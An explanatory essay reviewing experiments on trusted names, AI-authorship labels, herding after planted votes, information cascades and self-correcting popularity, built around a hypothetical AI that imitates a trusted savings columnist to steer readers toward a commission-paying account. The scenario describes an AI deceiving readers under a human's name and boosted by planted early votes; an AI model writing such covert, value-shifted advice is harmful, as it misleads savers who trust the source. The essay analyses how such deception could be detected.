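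Findings about which readers rely on which cues may not be very robust. *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, covers the related claim that the strength of an argument matters more to people who enjoy thinking. In a replication with 2,365 participants, strong arguments persuaded people more than weak ones, but there was no reliable sign that this depended on how much they enjoyed thinking.

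### Why different values look like ambiguous arguments

A text with subtly different values probably puts careful readers in the last row of the table. An ambiguous description lists some good features of a product and some unimpressive ones, and readers have to decide how much each one matters, which depends largely on their values. Suppose the column says that the account has easy withdrawals, a 3.1% rate and a helpful branch network. Whether that makes it a good choice depends on how much weight the rate deserves, and readers can infer from the columnist's name that somebody on the saver's side has already considered this. A loyal reader who thinks it over may well come up with her own reasons to support the columnist's advice, and the more she finds, the happier she will be with it.

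This is an inference from an experiment about an answering machine, and nobody seems to have repeated that experiment with texts that differ in values. If anything, the column gives readers less to judge by, because it never mentions the account that pays 4.2%, while the XT-100's description included the machine's weak points.

Relying on the name can be reasonable. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) reject the division into two modes and treat both names and arguments as evidence for a conclusion. On that view, a subscriber who has had fifteen years of good advice from a source has strong evidence that this week's advice is good too. But that evidence is about the source, and an AI imitating the source wrote this week's advice.

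### When readers expect better

A trusted name can also count against a text. *When expertise backfires* (Bohner, Ruder and Erb, 2002) found that students thought less of weak arguments when they came from an expert rather than a non-expert, apparently because they had expected better. When the arguments were ambiguous, the expert's name made students more favourable.

Familiarity with a source could help readers notice a departure from its usual views. Maheswaran and Chaiken found that even people with little at stake read carefully when a message contradicted what they had been led to expect. A subscriber who knows that the columnist always names the best rate in the market might be startled by 3.1%, while a newcomer would see nothing odd. The evidence is indirect, because these experiments set up expectations in the laboratory and didn't use authors whom people had read for years.

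An imitator can avoid surprising readers by staying close to what they already think. *Source Expertise and Persuasion* reports two studies in which people scrutinised experts more closely than non-experts when they disliked the message, but less closely when they agreed with it. Subscribers already believe in keeping emergency savings within reach, so an AI column that opens with that advice may get less scrutiny under the columnist's name than under a stranger's.

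All this affects how far approval falls when some readers notice the poor recommendation. If a share *f* of subscribers notice and a share *w* of those vote the column down, approval falls from 90% to

$$0.9 \times (1 - fw)$$

If 14.6% of readers notice and half of them forgive her, approval falls to about 83% instead of 77%. If 3% notice and half forgive her, it stays at about 89%. No experiment has measured *w* for an author whom readers have trusted for years. Bohner and colleagues' results suggest that *w* would be high for a glaring fault and low for an arguable one, and a competent imitator will stick to arguable faults.

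### Names and like counts together

Most websites show the source's name beside a popularity signal, and several experiments have varied one or both. In *Credibility Perceptions and Detection Accuracy of Fake News Headlines on Social Media*, Luo, Hancock and Markowitz (2020) asked people to tell real headlines from fake ones. Participants were right about 51% of the time, barely better than chance. A high number of Facebook likes made headlines more credible, so people did better on the real ones and worse on the fakes.

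*Examining the influence of social media cues and platform perceptions* (Tang and Millet, 2026) reports an experiment with 271 people. A credible source helped participants recognise real news but made them worse at spotting fake news. The number of endorsements had no significant effect. Overall, participants correctly identified 77% of the real posts and 57% of the fake ones.

A cue that helps people judge real items but hurts their judgement of fakes makes them readier to believe whatever carries it, but no better at telling the two apart. As a detector of fakes, Tang and Millet's participants had a hit rate of 57% and a false-alarm rate of 23%, so a judgement of "fake" multiplies the odds that a post is fake by 57/23, or about 2.5. If a trusted name cut the hit rate for imitations to a hypothetical 47%, while honest posts by unknown writers attracted as much suspicion as before, the multiplier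 would drop to about 2. The loss comes from comparing an imitation that has a trusted name with honest posts that don't. A publisher that compared the AI column with the columnist's own earlier work would avoid much of this problem, because the name would have reduced suspicion of both.

In one experiment, showing a like count of any size made false headlines *less* believable, which seems to contradict Luo and colleagues. True headlines lost credibility too. The experiment was one of five, with 20,477 participants in all. Its 7,788 participants were recruited through a website that teaches visitors about misinformation, and the counts may have reminded them that they were looking at social media. In a follow-up with 628 people, the differences weren't significant, and the counts didn't change participants' estimates of how many others believed a headline.

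Clearer signs of approval did have an effect. In another of the five experiments, some participants saw what percentage of earlier participants had believed each false headline. High percentages raised belief by 0.43 standard deviations compared with showing no percentage, but low percentages didn't significantly reduce it. Sceptical comments didn't reliably reduce belief in false headlines, but they reduced belief in true ones by about half a standard deviation. If ratings worked the same way, visible criticism would harm an honest column more than a misleading one, though this result comes from a single experiment with 730 people. An upvote score or star average can show disapproval, so it is probably more like those percentages than like a count of likes.

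The remaining two experiments varied the source. Adding the names of real news outlets to false headlines raised belief by only 0.15 standard deviations. The researchers also invented outlets and introduced them with a description and a credibility meter. Outlets presented as credible raised belief by 1.55 standard deviations compared with the others. Some participants may have taken the meter as a hint about how to answer. But the contrast also suggests that a name affects belief more when readers know more about the source, and subscribers know far more about their columnist than most people know about a news outlet named on a headline.

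Consensus seems to affect ambiguous arguments much as a trusted name does. In *Framing of majority and minority source information in persuasion*, Bohner, Dykema-Engblade and colleagues (2008) had 242 students read arguments from either a majority or a minority. When the researchers described the source as knowledgeable, a majority made ambiguous arguments more convincing but had the opposite effect on clear ones. When they described the source as similar to the participants, students accepted the majority's arguments uncritically. People usually think of those who vote on a website as fellow readers rather than experts, so the second result may be more relevant.

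Readers may also pay little attention to how many votes a score is based on. In an experiment that Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe, students learned from a poll that 80% of their fellow students supported or opposed a new exam. Students whom the exam would not affect gave a poll of ten people as much weight as a poll of 1,000.

### Labels that say "human" or "AI"

Some sites now tell readers whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* (2025), 846 people chose between human and AI answers to questions from Quora and Stack Overflow. Participants preferred the AI answers whether or not they could see who had written each one, but those who could see had a weaker preference. The difference was small, equivalent to at most 3 percentage points in the main analysis, and even that is uncertain because the analysis grouped participants by gender to calculate its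 margins of error, which leaves too few groups for a reliable result.

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, found a larger effect on judgments of taste. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. The researchers took 30 of Queneau's versions in English translation and had GPT-4, now an old model, rewrite the story in the same styles. They asked 556 people whether Queneau's or GPT-4's version better matched a given style, such as Cockney or science fiction. People chose the AI version 55.3% of the time with no labels, 47.8% with correct authorship labels, and 61.5% when the researchers swapped the labels.

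A human or trusted label may raise a text's score, and an AI label may lower it. Haverals and Martin's design can't separate these two effects, because whenever GPT-4's version carried the human label, Queneau's carried the AI label. The human label also named a famous author. *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* describes an earlier study by Zhang and Gosline in which attributing a text to a human expert raised its ratings, while knowing that AI was involved made little difference. But in *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions*, people rated texts lower when they believed an AI had written them. Both effects are probably real, and their relative size seems to depend on the task.

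Neither effect depends on what the text is for. Suppose the columnist uses AI to draft an honest column, checks it and discloses the AI use. Her readers may mark it down a little for that. The publisher's column, which hides both the AI and the commission, avoids that penalty and benefits from her name. If the two were equally well written, the dishonest one would probably score higher. An AI label could still help a crowd spot covert advertising on a site where most of the labelled material was covert advertising, but only because the two happened to occur together there.

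Labels had less influence when readers had something they could check. One of Queneau's exercises avoids the letter "e", but GPT-4's version used it nine times. Only 6 of 33 people chose that version when it was labelled as human, compared with 12 of 31 when it was correctly labelled. These numbers are too small to show that the human label hurt, but most people still didn't choose the text when it had that label. A subscriber who has a table of current savings rates can check the column in a similar way.

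Labels swayed AI judges more than they swayed people. Haverals and Martin gave the same comparisons to 13 language models from 2025 or earlier, and swapping the labels moved the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points, against 13.7 for people. When asked for reasons, the models often described the same text differently to suit the label. Claude Sonnet 4 praised the invented words in Queneau's science-fiction version when it was labelled as his, and found the same words excessive when it was labelled as AI. A credible source similarly influenced careful readers' thoughts about the answering machine. If a site had used models of that generation in place of human voters, the name would have affected its ratings more.

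### When the source hardly matters

Many experiments have found that source labels make little difference. *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024) reviews several. In one, making a headline's publisher more or less visible had no significant effect on how true people thought the headline was. In a field experiment, credibility badges beside news sources did not change how much people believed claims from unreliable sources. Other studies in the review did find that reputable outlets made news more believable. Ecker and colleagues conclude that the credibility of media outlets seems to matter less than that of individual people, which suggests that a columnist's byline influences belief more than a newspaper's logo does.

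Readers can judge many headlines plausible or absurd without knowing who published them, so the source has little effect. This fits the answering-machine experiment, in which careful readers ignored the source's name when the arguments plainly contradicted it. The null results are therefore good evidence that a trusted name won't make an absurd claim believable, but weaker evidence about its effect on a sensible-sounding recommendation that could be right or wrong.

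People can also lose trust in a source quickly. Ecker and colleagues had 292 people read invented news reports, including one in which a health researcher recommended a drug for menopause symptoms. Some versions added that the researcher had not disclosed funding from the drug's maker. People then relied less on the claim, although a direct correction reduced their reliance more, and the two together reduced it most. Each version with a challenge also said that readers should disregard the original information, so the conflict of interest may not explain the whole effect. If someone discovered and reported the publisher's commission, readers would probably rely less on the savings column too.

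Training may also help. *The Social Cognition of Misinformation and Implications for Psychological Interventions*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis, reports that a game that taught people about manipulation protected them against misinformation from news outlets on their own political side. In another experiment, a written lesson also helped, but signs of other people's approval still influenced its readers.

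### From false headlines to different values

Most experiments that combine names with popularity signals measure whether people believe false headlines. A false headline is wrong whatever the reader cares about, and some readers will know it. The savings column contains nothing false, so knowing the facts helps a reader only if she happens to know about the better account. That is a reason to expect names to matter at least as much for subtle differences in values as for false headlines.

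People also rely on a name for different things in the two cases. When they believe a headline because it comes from a good newspaper, they trust its reporters to have got the facts right. The columnist's readers trust her to be on their side, which is what the imitation has changed. Ecker and colleagues cite an experiment in which revealing a scientist's conflict of interest or past fraud reduced belief in the scientist's claims, but calling the scientist sloppy did not. Trust in someone's motives may therefore matter more than trust in their competence, and readers have few ways to check motives from a single column.

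A reader can believe a column, however, and still give it a thumbs-down because she dislikes the views it supports. The fairness judgements that Hovland and Weiss collected are closer to such a vote than measures of belief are, and the trusted name helped less with students who didn't already share an article's view. Among students who agreed with the article, 78% called it fair under a trusted name and 60% under a distrusted one. Among those who disagreed or had no opinion, the figures were 58% and 52%. Each percentage is based on only about 40 to 80 judgements, so the difference between the 18-point and 6-point gaps could be chance.

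If a trusted name does raise ratings, it would help an imitation least with readers who already have a firm view on the value at stake. Subscribers who think nobody should take commission for financial advice would be hard to win over with the columnist's name, if they knew about the commission. But most subscribers have probably never thought about how much interest is worth giving up for a helpful branch, so they are likely to let the columnist decide.

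## How earlier votes shape later ones

A reader who opens the savings column on a typical website can see how others have voted. If she adds an upvote to the 400 already there, she may have judged the column for herself and liked it, or the earlier votes may have swayed her. The more they swayed her, the less new information her vote adds.

### Telling herding from agreement

Herding and independent agreement can produce the same final score. Suppose 900 of 1,000 readers vote the column up. The score reflects 900 favourable opinions if they all judged it independently, but not many more than ten if the first ten liked it and most of the others followed them.

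Comparing raters who can see earlier ratings with raters who can't is an easy test to get wrong. *The Problem With Online Ratings*, an article by the management researcher Sinan Aral in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a study in which 66 students rated a music CD picked at random from Amazon. Most gave it two to four stars, while on Amazon five stars was by far the most common rating. The researchers concluded that people mostly buy, and then rate, music they already expect to like. Aral pointed out that the students, unlike Amazon customers, hadn't seen any earlier ratings, so herding on Amazon, where raters follow earlier ratings, could also explain the gap.

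In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a blog post about an experiment he ran with Aral, Taylor explains that a comment with a high score may simply be good, in which case later readers would like it anyway. Handing out votes at random separates the effect of earlier votes from the effect of quality. If chance decides which comments start with an extra vote, those comments are no better on average than the rest, so any later difference in their scores must come from the vote.

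### A random first vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran an experiment on a news site similar to Reddit, which they could not name. For five months from December 2010, they randomly gave new comments one upvote, one downvote or nothing. Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep* reports that 4,049 comments got an upvote, 1,942 got a downvote and 95,290 got nothing, for a total of 101,281. The site's users, who did not know about the experiment, then cast 308,515 votes on these comments.

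An early upvote made the first person to view a comment 32% more likely to upvote it. Later users did not offset this gain by downvoting more than usual, and the comments' final scores were 25% higher on average. These comments were also 30% more likely to reach a score of 10, which was rare on a site where the mean was 1.9.

These effects are modest in absolute terms. A quarter of 1.9 is about half a vote. Live Science's *Why Positive Online Ratings Hold Surprising Sway* reports that people viewed the comments more than 10 million times, so only about 3 views in 100 led to a vote. If first viewers voted about that often, a 32% rise means at most one more upvote per 100 first viewers. Herding of this size would not explain a column with 400 upvotes and no downvotes well, but it could easily determine which of two similar comments got the higher score.

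An initial downvote, by contrast, left a comment's final score about the same as if the researchers had done nothing. It made another downvote more likely, but it raised the chance of an upvote even more, and the two effects cancelled out.

The effect of upvotes also varied by topic. According to MIT News, there was herding in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, "fun" or general news. A savings column could go under either business or economics. The economist Matthew Jackson wondered whether herding depends on how subjective or emotional a topic is, but this experiment couldn't settle that. Some of the differences may also be chance, because the 4,049 upvoted comments were spread over seven topics.

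### What happens to a deserved downvote

If a crowd corrects unfair downvotes but adds to unearned upvotes, it may also cancel the few early downvotes from readers who noticed a real problem. Suppose the second person to read the savings column knows about the 4.2% account and votes the column down. Later readers see only the score, so they can't tell her downvote from one that a researcher assigned at random. Some of them may feel sorry for the columnist and vote the column up. If the publisher had cast an early upvote instead, later readers would have left the score alone or raised it further.

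That is an inference, because Muchnik and colleagues chose comments at random, and most of the downvoted ones presumably didn't deserve it. People who found nothing wrong with such a comment and upvoted it were judging it correctly. They might have been less likely to upvote it if they had found a fault. But a reader who looks for a fault in the savings column could easily miss the omission and mistake a deserved downvote for an unfair one.

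The researchers attributed the herding to a mixture of changed opinions, higher turnout and a general tendency among the site's users to upvote. Turnout and that tendency could cancel an early downvote by themselves, even if nobody thought it was unfair. Suppose a comment would normally get ten votes, eight up and two down, for a score of 6. If an early downvote attracts attention and twelve people then vote in the same proportions, their votes add 7.2 on average, and the score is 6.2 after subtracting the early downvote. A deserved downvote would be cancelled in the same way, as long as most other readers still liked the comment.

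Earlier votes may help detection more if they change readers' opinions than if they change who votes. Taylor says there was little sign that the planted votes attracted a different kind of voter, but that the same groups of users gave a different share of upvotes. If a downvote makes people read more critically, a few of them might compare savings rates and find the problem. Some of the extra downvotes on downvoted comments may have come from people who looked harder, though they could equally have come from people who followed the earlier vote.

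Subscribers' loyalty to the columnist probably makes it harder for the reader who noticed to lower the rating. Aral reports that a commenter's friends on the site were quicker to add their own upvotes after either an upvote or a downvote. After fifteen years, many of the columnist's subscribers may react the same way, even though they aren't her friends.

### When copying is rational

In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, published models in which sensible people ignore their own judgement because of what others have already chosen. Economists call this an information cascade. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises the models as showing that public signals crowd out private information and that a market can get stuck on an arbitrary outcome.

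An example shows how a cascade starts. Suppose a column is equally likely to be good or bad for savers. Readers vote one at a time on which it is, each seeing all earlier votes and trying to vote correctly. Each reader has a private impression of the column, which is right two times out of three. A reader who finds good and bad equally likely after weighing the earlier votes and her own impression votes with her impression.

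| Reader | Private impression | Earlier votes | Odds that the column is good | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Good | None | 2 to 1 | Up |
| Second | Good | 1 up | 4 to 1 | Up |
| Third | Bad | 2 up | 2 to 1 | Up |
| Fourth | Bad | 3 up | 2 to 1 | Up |

A good impression doubles the odds that the column is good, and a bad one halves them. The third reader has a bad impression, but she can infer that the two people before her had good ones, which together outweigh hers, so she votes the column up. The fourth reader knows that she would have voted it up whatever her impression, so he learns nothing from her vote. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him. The column could get 1,000 upvotes that reflect the impressions of only two people.

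A cascade starts as soon as one side is two votes ahead. If each impression is right with probability *p*, the first two readers are both wrong with probability (1 − *p*)² and both right with probability *p*². If they disagree, their votes cancel out and the next reader starts afresh. The chance that the crowd settles on the wrong answer is therefore

$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

When *p* is two thirds, that is 20%. If 101 such readers voted without seeing each other's votes, the majority would be wrong less than 1 time in 1,000.

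If readers take it for a real vote, one fake upvote raises the chance that a bad column ends up with lasting approval from 20% to 47%. The next reader has a one in three chance of getting a wrong impression of the column and upvoting it, which would complete the cascade. Otherwise, the reader's downvote cancels the fake upvote, and the chance of lasting approval returns to 20%.

In this model, a fake downvote would do as much harm to a good column. Muchnik and colleagues found no such symmetry, so cascades can't fully explain what happened on the site they studied. Unlike the model's voters, most people who read a comment don't vote, and those who do may only want to show that they enjoyed it, since they gain nothing by being right.

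Cascades are also easy to break. After two upvotes, the odds are 4 to 1 that the column is good. If the next reader looks up the day's savings rates instead of relying on an impression, and what she finds is 20 times more likely when a column is bad, the odds become 5 to 1 that it is bad, and she votes it down. Later readers should take her vote seriously if they understand that only strong evidence would make someone vote against the crowd. But they can't tell whether an anonymous downvote comes from evidence or a grudge, so she would do better to post a comment that mentions the 4.2% account.

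The calculation assumes that people's own impressions are usually right. That assumption fails for the savings column, because most readers would have a good impression of it. If only 15% would vote it down when judging alone, the crowd would get it wrong even without herding.

### Reddit and Stack Overflow

In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) repeated the experiment on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. They randomly upvoted, downvoted or left alone each of 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments, then checked the scores four days later and subtracted their own votes.

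Upvoted posts finished 11% higher than untreated ones on average, and were nearly 25% more likely to reach a score of 2,000. Downvoted posts finished 5% lower. An upvote didn't reliably raise a comment's average score, although some statistical tests found a difference in how the scores were distributed. A downvote lowered a comment's score by 37%. These averages can mislead, because a few posts score thousands while at least half finish with 2 or less. Still, Reddit's users did not correct unfair downvotes as the users in the earlier experiment had.

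The most likely reason is that Reddit puts high-scoring posts and comments where more people will see them. The site in the 2013 experiment did not sort comments by popularity, as *Meta*, a forum post about the paper, points out. On Reddit, an early vote changes how many people see an item as well as what they think of it. Reddit also showed only the top 200 comments by default, so in a long thread a single downvote could hide a comment from people who might have upvoted it. Most votes on Reddit are upvotes, so an item that more people see will usually score higher.

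This makes the inference about deserved downvotes less general. On a site that works like Reddit, a reader who noticed the commission might do lasting damage to the column with one early downvote. But if that reader also posts a comment that mentions the 4.2% account, the publisher needs only one downvote to make others much less likely to read it. Glenski and Weninger warn that users can downvote rival posts to push their own up the page. Planted votes on comments lost most of their effect if they came half an hour or an hour late, but on posts a vote after an hour worked about as well as an immediate one.

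Asking voters whether they follow earlier votes isn't a very reliable way to find out. Glenski and Weninger describe a survey in which Reddit users said that other people's votes had little influence on theirs. They also mention an older experiment in which Ward Hanson and Daniel Putler randomly raised the download counters of some software. Users were significantly more likely to download the programs whose counters were raised most.

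Herding seems to have disappeared on Stack Overflow. *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2022 experiment with 22,856 new questions, some of which were given one or two anonymous upvotes. The upvoted questions received about 12 more views than the usual 75, and their chance of getting a new answer rose from 56% to 65%. But they gained no more votes than other questions over the next four weeks, not counting the planted ones.

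This null result has limits. Untreated questions gained only 0.07 votes each on average. The margin of error just about rules out a 25% increase, but that would be fewer than two extra votes per 100 questions. Another table in the appendix shows upvoted questions 0.22 votes ahead, but does not indicate whether that includes the planted votes. Stack Overflow also requires users to have 15 reputation points before they can upvote, so many of the extra viewers may have been unable to do so.

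| Experiment | After a random upvote | After a random downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues, comments on a news site | 25% higher | No lasting change |
| Glenski and Weninger, Reddit posts | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Glenski and Weninger, Reddit comments | No clear change in the average | 37% lower |
| Wachs and colleagues, Stack Overflow questions | No extra votes | Not tested |

Because herding varies so much, a correction that suits one site could be wrong for another. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, a 2025 paper, uses a site's own records to estimate how much more likely people are to vote with the current majority than against it.

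An upvote also influences its recipient. Jiang (2025), in *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions*, gave single anonymous upvotes to Stack Overflow answers in an experiment with 12,182 people. Recipients became about 15% more likely to write another answer, and they were also more likely to upvote or downvote other people's posts. An undeserved upvote could therefore encourage an author to write more of the same, as well as leading the next reader to rate the post higher.

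### Who follows the crowd

Star ratings show something that simple votes don't: it matters which readers give way. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, model a site where each person sees the average so far and then gives a rating between that average and her own opinion. Let *r* be the rating she would give alone and λ the weight she gives to the average, from 0 for someone who ignores it to 1 for someone who copies it. If μ is the average rating that people would give independently, then with enough raters the visible average settles at

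$$R^* = \mu - \frac{\text{Cov}(\lambda, r)}{1 - E[\lambda]}$$

If critics and admirers are equally easy to influence, the covariance is zero and the average rating ends up where it would have been without herding, however much people copy each other. If one group is easier to influence, herding permanently distorts the average.

Suppose 85% of subscribers would give the savings column 90 out of 100, and the 15% who noticed the poor recommendation would give it 10. If they all rated independently, the average would be 78. But if the critics doubt themselves because the columnist is famous and everyone else seems happy, they might give the visible average a weight of 0.6, while the admirers give it 0.2. The average would then settle at about 84. If the critics ignored the average and the admirers still gave it 0.2, it would settle at about 76. Nobody has measured these weights for a trusted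 columnist, but experiments on trusted names give some reason to expect self-doubt when a fault is arguable. The American Marketing Association's *What Drives Herding Behavior in Online Ratings* (2019) reports that herding depends on how experienced a rater is, so the weights seem to differ between people.

AI models can herd too, which matters if a site uses them as voters. In *Herd Behavior* (2025), researchers let AI agents revise their answers after seeing other agents' answers. Herding was strongest when an agent was unsure of its own answer and the others seemed confident. Agents also conformed more when the researchers told them the others had higher status or relevant expertise. Under some carefully chosen conditions, seeing the others' answers improved the group's performance.

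Hiding the votes might not make AI voters independent. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* describes a simulated freight market in which language models choose between carriers. The models agree from the start without seeing each other's choices, because they share prior assumptions. Ten copies of one model that all approve of the savings column may therefore provide little more evidence than one copy.

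### When visible votes help

Seeing other people's votes can also improve the result. Celis, Krafft and Kobe (2016), in *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems*, object to the common assumption in herding research that votes people cast alone show an item's real quality, because a crowd can have bad taste without any herding. To measure quality independently of votes, they tested how well people learned from explanations that a crowd had chosen.

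The experiment used two short, purpose-built online courses, one on programming and one on styles of art, with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers as students. For each question, ten people wrote explanations of their answers. Groups of 25 others then took the lesson, answered the question and upvoted the explanations they thought were good. In some groups, voters saw the running totals, with the most popular explanations at the top, while in another they saw no totals and the order was random. About 100 new students per condition in each course then took a test using each group's top two explanations, and rated their own skill before and after.

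Students reported learning more from explanations chosen by visible votes than from those chosen by hidden votes. They also reported learning more from them than from explanations the researchers had picked, although outside professors rated the researchers' choices higher. Average test scores were also higher with visible votes than with hidden votes, but the difference was not statistically significant. The clearest benefit was therefore in how much students felt they had learned, which is weaker evidence because people can be pleased with an explanation that taught them little.

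Celis and colleagues suspected that visible votes drew attention to good explanations that people voting independently would have missed. In the art course, votes were more concentrated on a few explanations when people could see earlier votes. The programming course had few good explanations, so voters tended to pick the same ones whether or not they could see earlier votes. But the researchers could not establish the mechanism. For example, some voters might have voted against the trend to help explanations they thought were underrated. The study's design also makes it impossible to separate the effect of seeing the totals from that of having the popular explanations at the top.

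These voters were in a good position to judge. They had just taken the lesson and tried the question, so they had some idea of what would help another student, and they could compare ten explanations side by side. A subscriber, by contrast, sees only one column. If the site showed her ten columnists' answers to the same question about $10,000 of savings, a few early upvotes might bring the one that mentioned the 4.2% rate to the top of the page, where other savers could check it.

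## Whether popularity returns to what people would choose alone

A few early upvotes could just as easily put the answer that recommends the 3.1% account at the top of the page. Later savers might then push it back down or add to its lead. It is hard to tell which from a real website, because each page collects its votes only once and nobody can see what would have happened after a different start. Researchers get around this by running the same contest several times with separate groups of people.

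### Forty-eight songs in eight worlds

The best-known experiment of this kind is the Music Lab, described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006). The researchers built a website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors who clicked on a song heard it, rated it from one star ("I hate it") to five ("I love it"), and could then download it for free.

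The website randomly put a fifth of its visitors in an independent condition, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest equally among eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. The worlds had the same songs and similar people, so large differences between their download rankings had to come from chance and people's reactions to the counts.

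The researchers did this twice, with about 700 people in each world each time. In the first experiment, 7,149 participants saw the songs in a three-column grid, in an order that was random for each person. In the second, 7,192 participants saw the songs in a single list. In the eight worlds, the website sorted this list from most to least downloaded.

A song's share of downloads in the independent condition measured its appeal, meaning how often people choose it when they can't see what others chose. Salganik and colleagues call this "quality". They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient. If *S* is the number of songs and *m*ᵢ is song *i*'s share of all downloads in a world, then

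$$G = \frac{1}{2S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\lvert m_i - m_j\rvert$$

This is 0 when all songs get the same number of downloads and close to 1 when one of many songs gets every download. For two songs with 75% and 25% of the downloads, it is 0.25.

To measure unpredictability, they compared the same song across worlds. If there are *W* worlds and song *i* has a share *m*ᵢ,ᵥ of the downloads in world *v*, its unpredictability is the average gap between all pairs of worlds:

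$$u_i = \frac{2}{W(W-1)}\sum_{v<w}\lvert m_{i,v} - m_{i,w}\rvert$$

If a song gets 10% of the downloads in one world, 3% in another and 2% in a third, the gaps between worlds are 7, 8 and 1 percentage points. The song's unpredictability is the average gap, about 5.3 points, and the market's unpredictability is the average over all songs.

Visible download counts made the charts more unequal in all eight worlds of both experiments and made a song's success harder to predict. Both effects were stronger with the sorted list. That comparison is less certain, because the two experiments recruited from different parts of the same website and the share of women rose from 36% to 74%. The most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but the songs in between could have almost any result.

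The counts seem to have affected which songs people listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it, according to a later analysis described in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (Epstein, Groh and colleagues, 2021). Participants listened to fewer than four songs on average, so they needed some way to choose. In another experiment, people had time to try all ten songs, and the researchers found no effect of social influence. A high score may similarly determine whether a saver opens a column. It can still influence her vote after she opens it, as the experiments with random upvotes on comments showed.

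Epstein and colleagues repeated the Music Lab experiment with pictures of imaginary animals that an AI had made by blending real ones. Visible votes again made popularity more unequal and less predictable. In many of the worlds where votes were hidden, people came to favour dog-like animals with eyes and a head. In several of the worlds with visible votes, people instead favoured underwater creatures with no eyes, nose or head. But only 549 people voted, or about 34 in each of the 16 worlds, which is too few to show whether those tastes would have lasted.

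### Turning the chart upside down

Salganik and Watts reported a harsher test in 2008, with 12,207 participants. After an opening period with accurate download counts, they reversed the song rankings in two worlds. The most popular song, with 128 downloads, swapped counts and list positions with the least popular, which had 9. The second most popular song swapped with the 47th, and so on through all 24 pairs. From then on, the website added real downloads to the false counts.

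As Epstein and colleagues summarise the results, some songs became popular because they had appeared popular, but the best songs recovered in the long run. The false chart also weakened the link between appeal and popularity and reduced total downloads. Perhaps visitors who trusted the chart tried a few songs they didn't like and gave up.

Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reexamined the data to see how far the recovery had gone. The swap had put the less appealing song ahead in 20 of the 24 pairs, and in all 20 the more appealing song then gained ground in both worlds. Among the second half of the people who came after the swap, the best song had 75 downloads and the worst had 74 in one world, compared with 99 and 58 in the other.

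The most popular song in the market recovered slowly against the least popular one, with a score of 75 to 74. When the experiment ended, the least popular song in one of the two worlds still had more downloads since the swap than the most popular song. A publisher that bought early votes for the savings column wouldn't need them to work forever, since most people probably read a column in its first few days.

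### Why a false start tends to fade

Van de Rijt argues that people do follow the crowd, but usually not closely enough to keep a false start going. Suppose only 15% of people would choose option A over option B if they chose alone, but by accident 95% of the first group chose A. If the next people give equal weight to their own preferences and to the crowd, 55% of them will choose A, which is halfway between 15% and 95%. If the two groups are the same size, A's share of all choices drops to 75%. The third group therefore sees weaker support for A and chooses it less often. Continuing the arithmetic with more groups of the same size gives:

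| Group | A's share of all earlier choices | Share of this group that chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet | 95% |
| 2 | 95% | 55% |
| 3 | 75% | 45% |
| 4 | 65% | 40% |
| 5 | 59% | 37% |
| 6 | 54% | 35% |
| 7 | 51% | 33% |

A loses its overall majority during the seventh group, and its share eventually falls to 15%, the share it would have had if nobody had followed anyone. This is self-correction, in which popularity returns to the more appealing option after the other takes an early lead. It is slow, though. With 20 people in each group, A would still be ahead after 120 votes, and its share would still be 24% after 100 groups, or 2,000 votes. At least half of the Reddit posts in Glenski and Weninger's experiment finished with a score of 2 or less, so many items would never get enough votes for an early lead to fade.

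Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s fit this pattern. He asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after a group of actors had all given the same obviously wrong answer. Participants repeated the wrong answer 37% of the time, but only 9% of the time if one other person gave the right answer. A majority for the wrong answer could not last at those rates, because people repeated it less than half the time even when the group was unanimous.

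In an experiment designed to produce information cascades, people guessed which of two urns a coloured ball came from after seeing earlier guesses. When about 90% of the earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of participants guessed wrong, and when about 64% were wrong, 57% did. The majority for the wrong urn shrank in both cases because people gave their own ball more weight than they should under the cascade model.

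A wine tasting is closer to the problem of imitation. Participants tasted three glasses after seeing fake ratings from four other people. Two glasses held the same wine, but the fake ratings praised one and panned the other. Participants rated the praised glass higher 66% of the time, counting ties as half. The third glass had vinegar in it, and only 17% of participants agreed with the fake ratings that it was better than the panned glass. The ratings had more influence when the wines were identical than when participants could taste the vinegar.

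None of these experiments ran long enough to show the less appealing option losing its lead for good, so van de Rijt ran a larger one with 5,068 people. They answered seven questions, such as which of two paintings they liked more or which of two film stars would make the better president. When people chose alone, between 31% and 41% picked the less appealing option. In the main condition, participants saw false starting counts that gave this option about 93% of the earlier choices. About half of the first hundred people chose it. By the end, it had lost its majority on all seven questions, and its share of the real choices was between 34% and 43%, close to its share when people chose alone.

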